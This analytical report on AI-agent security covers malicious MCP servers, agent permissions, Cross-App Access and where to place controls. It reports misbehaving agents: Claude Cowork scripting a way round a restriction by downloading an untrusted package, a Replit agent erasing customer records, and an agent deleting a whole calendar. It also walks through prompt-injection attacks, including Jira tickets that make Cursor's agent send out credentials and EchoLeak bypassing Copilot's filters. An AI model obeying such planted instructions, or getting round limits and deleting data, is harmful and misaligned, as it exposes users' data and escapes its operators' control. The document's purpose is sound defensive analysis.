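MCP servers tend to have predictable names, which makes them good targets. In June 2026 OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a malicious package called mcp-server-postgres, which impersonated the official Postgres MCP server but lacked the publisher's prefix in the official name. The fake sent information about the computer to an outside address as soon as somebody installed it, before any model could use it. The record does not describe a model inventing the name, but a model or a hurried developer could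 easily guess it.

In the 18 October episode, Thomas Roccia, a senior security researcher at Microsoft, presented Proximity, a scanner for malicious MCP servers. He had also built NOVA, an open-source tool for detecting hostile prompts. A scanner can help against tool poisoning because the malicious text has to appear in a description that the model can read, and the scanner can read it too.

Scanners are less likely to catch the other attacks. One that reads only descriptions would miss a line of code that copies emails. A scanner that also reads code could find that line in a local server, but it can't read a remote server's code, which stays on the operator's computers. A scan also covers only the server as it was at the time. Koi caught postmark-mcp because its system detected a change in behaviour between versions, so a company gains more from scanning every update than from scanning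 each server once before approving it.

### Whether prompt injection is the main problem

Jason Haddix of Arcanum Information Security and Daniel Miessler discussed prompt injection in an *AI Security Podcast* interview on 9 September. One chapter of the interview describes it as a "fundamental, unsolved problem". They also described how attackers deliver attacks through the model to a company's developers and connected applications.

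The security research blog mbgsec documents an attack of this kind that works through Jira. Many companies have a mailbox that automatically turns incoming emails into Jira tickets, and the researchers found hundreds of these addresses with Google searches. An attacker emails one of them, which creates a ticket containing instructions. When a developer asks the coding tool Cursor to look through the tickets over MCP, the instructions take over its agent, which collects credentials from the developer's computer and sends them out. The attacker doesn't need a Jira account, and the attack works even if the MCP server isn't malicious.

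Filters have a poor record against determined attackers. In June 2025 Gibler's newsletter summarised EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending an email, without the victim clicking anything (tl;dr sec's *Google Cloud CISO Interview, AWS Threat Technique Catalog, Finding Secrets with AI*). Aim Security, which found the flaw, bypassed Microsoft's injection classifiers, then the removal of links and images, and finally a restriction on which sites the page could contact. Such attacks can also be hard to investigate. Haddix and Miessler discussed privacy rules in some regions that prevent companies from logging prompts, so investigators may never see the malicious text.

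Rajan and Sima still ranked prompt injection as the top risk in December. Sounil Yu, a security executive, disagreed on the show in May 2026, calling it a "red herring" compared with the unexpected behaviour of agents themselves. For example, an employee might ask an agent to clear out old meetings and find it has deleted the whole calendar. No attacker is involved, so even a perfect filter against prompt injection would let the request through.

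The 2026 episodes give Yu some support. In a January interview, Dev Rishi listed IT leaders' three biggest fears as shadow agents (agents that staff use without approval), governance and the difficulty of undoing what an agent has done. Prompt injection was not among them. This is weak evidence, because Rishi's company, Rubrik, sells a product, Agent Rewind, that undoes agents' actions. The calendar attack that Elie Bursztein described in April 2026 counts against Yu, because it shows that outsiders could still make an agent act without a click from its user.

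Calling prompt injection a "red herring" therefore goes too far, though Yu is right that stopping every injection would leave a serious problem. Narrow permissions limit the damage from both injections and accidents. Recovery works much better for accidents, because a company can restore a deleted calendar from a backup but can't get stolen invoices back. An attacker also looks for the most valuable thing the agent is allowed to do and keeps trying, whereas nothing directs an agent that misinterprets a request toward the worst available action. The hosts' ranking still makes sense for an agent that reads outside text and can send data out.

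### The hosts' review of their predictions

On 19 December Rajan and Sima reviewed their own predictions for 2025 and declared all nine correct, though some were loose enough to make that easy. The *AI Security Podcast* notes from January do support the prediction about data security, which they describe as a possible "real winner" of the year.

The hosts' verdict that agentic AI was overhyped is harder to match with the January notes, which referred to its "potential" and its role in transforming security operations. The notes to the security plan episode later that month described it as set to transform businesses. The hosts may have been more sceptical on air than the notes suggest. "Overhyped" is also a difficult prediction to disprove, since it specifies no level of use. The hosts were more specific about production systems, concluding that mature AI systems had failed to spread beyond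 narrow uses because of high costs and poor reliability.

Earlier in December the hosts had also discussed why nobody could explain the specific risks of "agentic AI". This was a fair criticism of marketing, but the attack through Jira tickets was a very specific risk, and Haddix and Miessler had discussed that type of attack on the show three months before.

Agent use has grown since the review, as the rise in MCP downloads suggests, but not evenly. Rishi's January interview has a chapter on why companies' agents were stuck in "read-only" mode, able to look things up but not to change anything. That restriction does more to prevent unwanted changes, such as edits to a calendar, than to prevent data theft. The attacks on Slack's assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot both stole information from assistants that only had to read it and display an answer.

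## Whose permissions an agent should use and how to enforce them, 2026

A company that follows the hosts' January 2025 advice on least privilege still has to choose whose permissions an agent uses. The agent can use those of the person who gives it a task, or it can have its own account. Rajan, Sima and their guests discussed this choice throughout 2026, along with which software should enforce the limits. Many of the guests had products to sell for enforcing them.

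### Borrowed permissions and separate accounts

In an invented example, a company gives all its staff a document agent whose account can read 50,000 documents. An analyst whose own login opens only 2,000 of them asks the agent about next year's redundancies. The storage system checks the agent's account, which is allowed to read the redundancy plan, so it returns the plan and the agent summarises it for the analyst. The analyst can now reach 48,000 documents that the company never meant to show them, without stealing a password or tricking the model.

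The agent is a confused deputy. Rajan and Sima made this identity problem one of their eight predictions for 2026 and discussed it for almost eight minutes in the *AI Security Podcast* episode of 28 January. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw that could let an agent with read access across an organisation leak private code to an outsider.

If the document agent uses the analyst's permissions, the storage system blocks its access to the redundancy plan and the other 47,999 documents. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, argued for this approach at the RSA conference in 2026, saying that an agent acting for a person should never have more privileges than that person (ClawdBytes, 2026).

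That is a sensible upper limit, but it can still be far too high. Suppose the analyst needs only 40 of the 2,000 documents. An agent that follows a planted instruction can expose the other 1,960, and it can delete files if the analyst can. An administrator's agent would have access to all 50,000.

Graham Neray, chief executive of Oso, discussed this problem on 4 June. According to the episode summary, human permissions are already too broad, and agents lack the judgment that stops most people from misusing them. The summary says that letting agents borrow these permissions can lead to privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended), but that giving them separate accounts is complex. Oso sells authorisation software and sponsored the episode, so Neray had a commercial reason to present the problem as unsolved. The concern has other support, since ClawdBytes reports that OpenAI's coding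 agent Codex held a GitHub token covering every repository its developer had authorised.

A separate account suits an agent that works without a caller, such as one that files new contracts overnight. The company can limit the account to one folder. But if staff can also send the agent questions, it may answer using documents they cannot open, as the shared agent did.

A company can combine the two approaches by allowing a request only when both the agent and its caller have access. Suppose it limits the document agent to 5,000 policy documents, of which the analyst can open 300. When the agent works for the analyst, it can read only those 300. The storage system must therefore identify both the agent and the analyst. Keycard's *The Vercel Breach* describes a service that checks the user, the agent, the action and the resource before issuing a short-lived token for one task. Keycard sells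 such a service, but the service builds on OAuth token exchange, a published standard.

The check becomes harder when one agent calls another. The *Cloud Security Podcast* notes of 18 August call this the "two-hop problem". If the analyst's assistant passes the question to the document agent, that agent may see only the assistant's identity and apply the wrong limit. The assistant has to pass on the analyst's identity in a form the next system can verify. Writing the analyst's name in the message is not enough, because a model can write any name.

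### Bursztein's mandate and the order of tool use

Elie Bursztein suggested a narrower basis for access in his interview with Rajan on 29 April. He argued that companies should treat agents like contractors with a "mandate" that others can verify, and that an agent's identity is neither a workload (a running program) nor an action. A contractor hired to fix the boiler may have a key to the whole building, but the job does not include reading the post.

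A mandate might allow the document agent only to read one folder of supplier contracts and send a summary to the analyst, and it might expire after an hour. Ordinary code can check all of those terms. Even if the analyst can open 2,000 documents, the agent can open only the contracts in that folder.

Someone still has to write the mandate, and the interview has a five-minute chapter on translating natural language into "verifiable smart contracts", but the notes do not explain the method. If a model does the translation, it may misread the request or set the terms too broadly, and the code will then enforce the wrong terms. The analyst could approve the terms first, but would have to read them carefully every time. Like least privilege, mandates are therefore better suited to a specific task, such as paying a particular invoice, than to an open-ended request for help.

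Bursztein also recommended controlling the order in which an agent uses its tools. For example, it should never read private banking data and then browse the internet. Once the model has read an account balance, it can leak the balance by including it in a web address, as in the attack on Slack's assistant. The surrounding program can prevent this by removing the browsing tool as soon as banking data enters the conversation. An employee who wants to compare savings rates with their balance can have the agent look up the rates first.

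Looking up the rates first keeps the balance private, but the money may still be at risk if the agent can also make transfers, because a malicious page can plant an instruction that the agent follows once it reaches the bank. Meta's "Agent Rule of Two", which Sounil Yu discussed on the show in May, limits an agent working without human supervision to two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The savings agent has all three if it can make transfers, so a person should approve each transfer.

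### How Cross-App Access works

On 2 July Ely Kahn, chief product officer of the identity company Okta, presented Cross-App Access on the *Cloud Security Podcast*. Okta (2025) had announced it a year earlier as an extension of OAuth that lets IT teams decide which applications may connect. With ordinary OAuth, an employee often makes that decision alone on a consent screen. Okta's *Old security challenges, new AI risks* explains that Cross-App Access moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their applications.

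SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the example of a product manager who asks Claude to prepare a summary of whether a product is ready to launch. Claude needs project milestones from Asana, a task-tracking product. The protocol works as follows:

1. The manager signs in to Claude through the company's identity provider, which gives the application a signed token identifying the manager.
2. The application sends this token back to the identity provider and requests permission to connect to Asana.
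3. The identity provider checks the company's policy for this user, this application and the requested access. If the policy allows the connection, it returns a short-lived signed statement, called an ID-JAG, addressed to Asana's authorization server.
4. The application presents the statement to that server, which checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, and then issues an access token for Asana.
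5. The application uses the access token to request the milestones, and Asana applies the manager's own permissions.

The manager never sees a consent screen for Asana, and nobody has to paste a permanent key into the assistant. This is an improvement for companies whose staff connect agents to dozens of products. It also benefits Okta, which sells identity providers, although competitors can implement the protocol too. According to the notes to Kahn's episode, there are more than 25 partners, including Anthropic. An application outside that group may still need an ordinary consent screen or a key.

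The protocol doesn't fully support some of the claims made for Cross-App Access. Okta says it removes standing privilege by using tokens "scoped only to what the agent needs". However, a token can be no narrower than the scopes Asana offers. If Asana had a single scope for all projects, an agent that needed to read one milestone would get access to every project. Okta also describes a central audit trail of an agent's actions, but the identity provider takes no part in the fifth step. It can record that Claude received permission to connect to Asana, while the record of which projects Claude opened has to come from Asana's logs.

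The same gap affects the "kill switch" that Kahn recommended for rogue agents. The identity provider can stop issuing statements immediately, but an existing Asana token may keep working until it expires unless Asana cancels it. The protocol also requires a signed-in user, so it does not by itself determine what an overnight agent with no caller may do. For that agent's identity, the notes mention SPIFFE, a standard that lets programs prove their identity cryptographically but does not control what data they may open.

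Kahn placed authorization for agents on four levels. The notes describe only the lowest, broad API keys, and the highest, intent-based security, which they call the "North Star". Like Bursztein's mandate, intent-based security would make access depend on the purpose of the task. Somebody would have to translate that purpose into rules that software can check.

### A stolen token and an employee's consent

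The notes to Kahn's episode also mention a recent attack in which a "vibe-coding company" lost all its source code. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI model. The attacker reportedly exploited a third-party AI agent's long-lived token, which had excessive permissions. This account relies only on the notes, which do not name the company or link to a report.

The closest documented case is the breach of Vercel, the cloud platform that makes the vibe-coding tool v0. According to SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026), Vercel confirmed that an attacker had compromised Context.ai, a third-party AI tool. The attacker used an OAuth token to enter a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account and from there reached internal systems. Choda's *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026* (2026) describes the loss as a limited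 group of customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain keys and passwords. Kahn may have meant this breach, but the stolen material doesn't match.

The Vercel case supports his argument about tokens. The employee had signed up for Context.ai's consumer product with a work account and, according to Context.ai's disclosure as quoted by Averlon, enabled "allow all" for the requested Google permissions. Trend Micro (2026) dates the first compromise to February, about two months before Vercel disclosed the breach, and attributes it to password-stealing malware. Arcade points out that the attacker did not use prompt injection or MCP. The AI product mattered because it had requested and stored a token with broad permissions.

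Cross-App Access would have prevented this only if Vercel had also stopped employees from approving outside applications in the usual way. Averlon argues that a Google Workspace setting that blocks applications an administrator has not approved would have prevented the employee's original authorization. Turning on that setting is an easier first step than adopting a new protocol.

Companies also need to remove access that nobody uses. Kolhe (2026) reports in *Identity and Authorization* that in the breach of Drift, an AI chatbot sold by Salesloft, attackers compromised more than 700 organisations, and tokens had remained active for months after the work that required them ended. Immler, a representative of Okta, which was also a Drift customer, told SC Media that Okta escaped because it had restricted where the token would work. This is Okta's own account, but the method is sound, because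 a thief who copies a restricted token also needs access to a permitted machine or network.

### Browser, laptop or gateway

Rajan and Sima had discussed where to enforce such limits on 29 May 2025, in an episode about enterprise browsers, which companies control and can use to restrict copying, hide personal data on a page or require an extra login step. The hosts presented the browser as an easy entry point for agents and discussed using it to monitor them. According to the episode summary, employees do 90% or more of their work in a browser, while a chapter heading gives the figure as 99% of their time. Neither figure has a source. The episode also includes a sceptical chapter on whether companies would pay for browser security.

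Each place to enforce limits covers different actions:

| Place | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Agents that work through web pages | Scripts and programs outside the browser |
| Endpoint software on the laptop | Local commands, downloads and MCP servers | Agents that run in a supplier's cloud |
| Network proxy | Connections that pass through it | Actions that stay on the laptop |
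| MCP gateway | Tool calls that pass through it | Commands and direct connections that do not use MCP |
| The application or database | Requests for its own data, by any route | What an agent does with the data afterwards |

Rajan's August 2026 episode with Michael Leland of Island includes an example that shows the weakness of relying on the browser. When Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, hits a restriction, it may write a Python script and download an untrusted package to finish the job, and a browser may not detect any of that. The episode notes still call the browser the ultimate line of defence for monitoring what users intend, but one chapter covers why Island, which built its business on an enterprise browser, expanded to the desktop for AI. That expansion suggests that Island found the browser insufficient.

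Other guests favoured putting controls where their own products work. Brandon Dixon of Ent AI argued for modelling behaviour on the endpoint, according to the *Cloud Security Podcast* notes. Jasson Casey of Beyond Identity, which sponsored his April episode, argued for tying identity to the device. Neray wanted controls outside the AI product, where Oso would sell them. These arguments may all be partly right, but a CISO should not treat them as independent advice.

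Limits in the application or database are the hardest for an agent to avoid, because it has to pass them to get the data. In the invented example, 48,000 documents still leaked because the storage system enforced its permissions correctly but checked the wrong account.

Toni de la Fuente, creator of the open-source security tool Prowler, gave a related rule on 20 February: never connect MCP directly to a database. The notes give no reason, but a direct connection can bypass an application's access rules. Suppose a sales application lets each representative see only their own customers. An MCP server connected directly to the application's database uses one database account and may run any query the model writes, so a representative could use it to see everyone's customers.

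A safer design puts an API between the MCP server and the database. The API might offer a function that looks up one customer, checks that the representative is responsible for them and returns only the necessary fields. This design takes longer to build, and it helps only if the API checks the representative's permissions and not just the server's. De la Fuente's rule is a good default for live business data, but not every direct connection is dangerous. Some databases can restrict access row by row, and a company could connect a copy containing only harmless data.

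### Coaching developers or blocking them

In his February interview with Rajan, Bryan Woolgar-O'Neil argued that trying to block MCP servers on developers' laptops would ultimately fail. Blocked developers may switch to personal laptops, where the company cannot see what they do. He preferred to coach developers as they worked. For example, a developer who connects an agent to a live database might see a warning that suggests using a test copy.

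His claim that 70% of MCP servers run locally is part of this argument, but the notes to *Is Developer Friendly AI Security Possible with MCP & Shadow AI* are inconsistent about what it measures. The summary refers to 70% of servers, while a chapter title refers to 70% of usage. These could differ greatly, since a developer might install seven local servers and rarely open them while using three remote ones all day. Neither version has a stated basis, so the figure supports little more than the view that local servers are common. Woolgar-O'Neil's company, Harmonic Security, also has a product to sell, a "developer-friendly" MCP gateway advertised in a sponsor's message in tl;dr sec.

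The Vercel breach is a strong case for blocking. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* argues that a default-deny policy would have prevented the employee from granting those privileges, and recommends the same approach for laptops. Coaching might also have worked, but only if the employee had heeded the warning. A warning is too late if it comes after someone has installed a malicious MCP server.

Blocking is easiest to justify when a decision is rare and its consequences are serious. An employee seldom needs to give an outside application access to a whole Google account, so waiting a day for approval is tolerable. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in that time, and stopping each one for approval would make the agent useless. Okta itself warns that repeated consent prompts tire users and make them more likely to approve risky permissions. The same problem affects the "human in the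 loop" checks recommended in Neray's episode.

Coaching also requires somebody to read the advice, but developers at Lovable, which makes software for building applications with AI, were running groups of agents overnight. Igor Andriushchenko, the company's head of security, told Rajan in April that he used privileged access management, which controls access to powerful accounts, to keep agents away from production secrets. He also preferred deny lists, which block named actions, to allow lists, which permit only named ones. A deny list lets an agent do unexpected but useful work. But an agent that cannot run a forbidden command may write a script with the same effect, as the Claude Cowork example suggests. Keeping the production password from the agent is more reliable than listing every command that could misuse it.

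Neray objected to blanket bans on destructive actions because agents often have to delete things to do their work. The example in his episode is `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and its contents without confirmation. A developer may want an agent to use it on temporary files but not on the company's only copy of its code. Neray would set permissions on the particular resource or data instead of banning an action outright. Kolhe's account of a Replit coding agent that erased 1,206 customer records supports this approach. Either a ban on deletion or an account that could delete only test data would have protected those records, but only the restricted account would have let the agent keep clearing test data.
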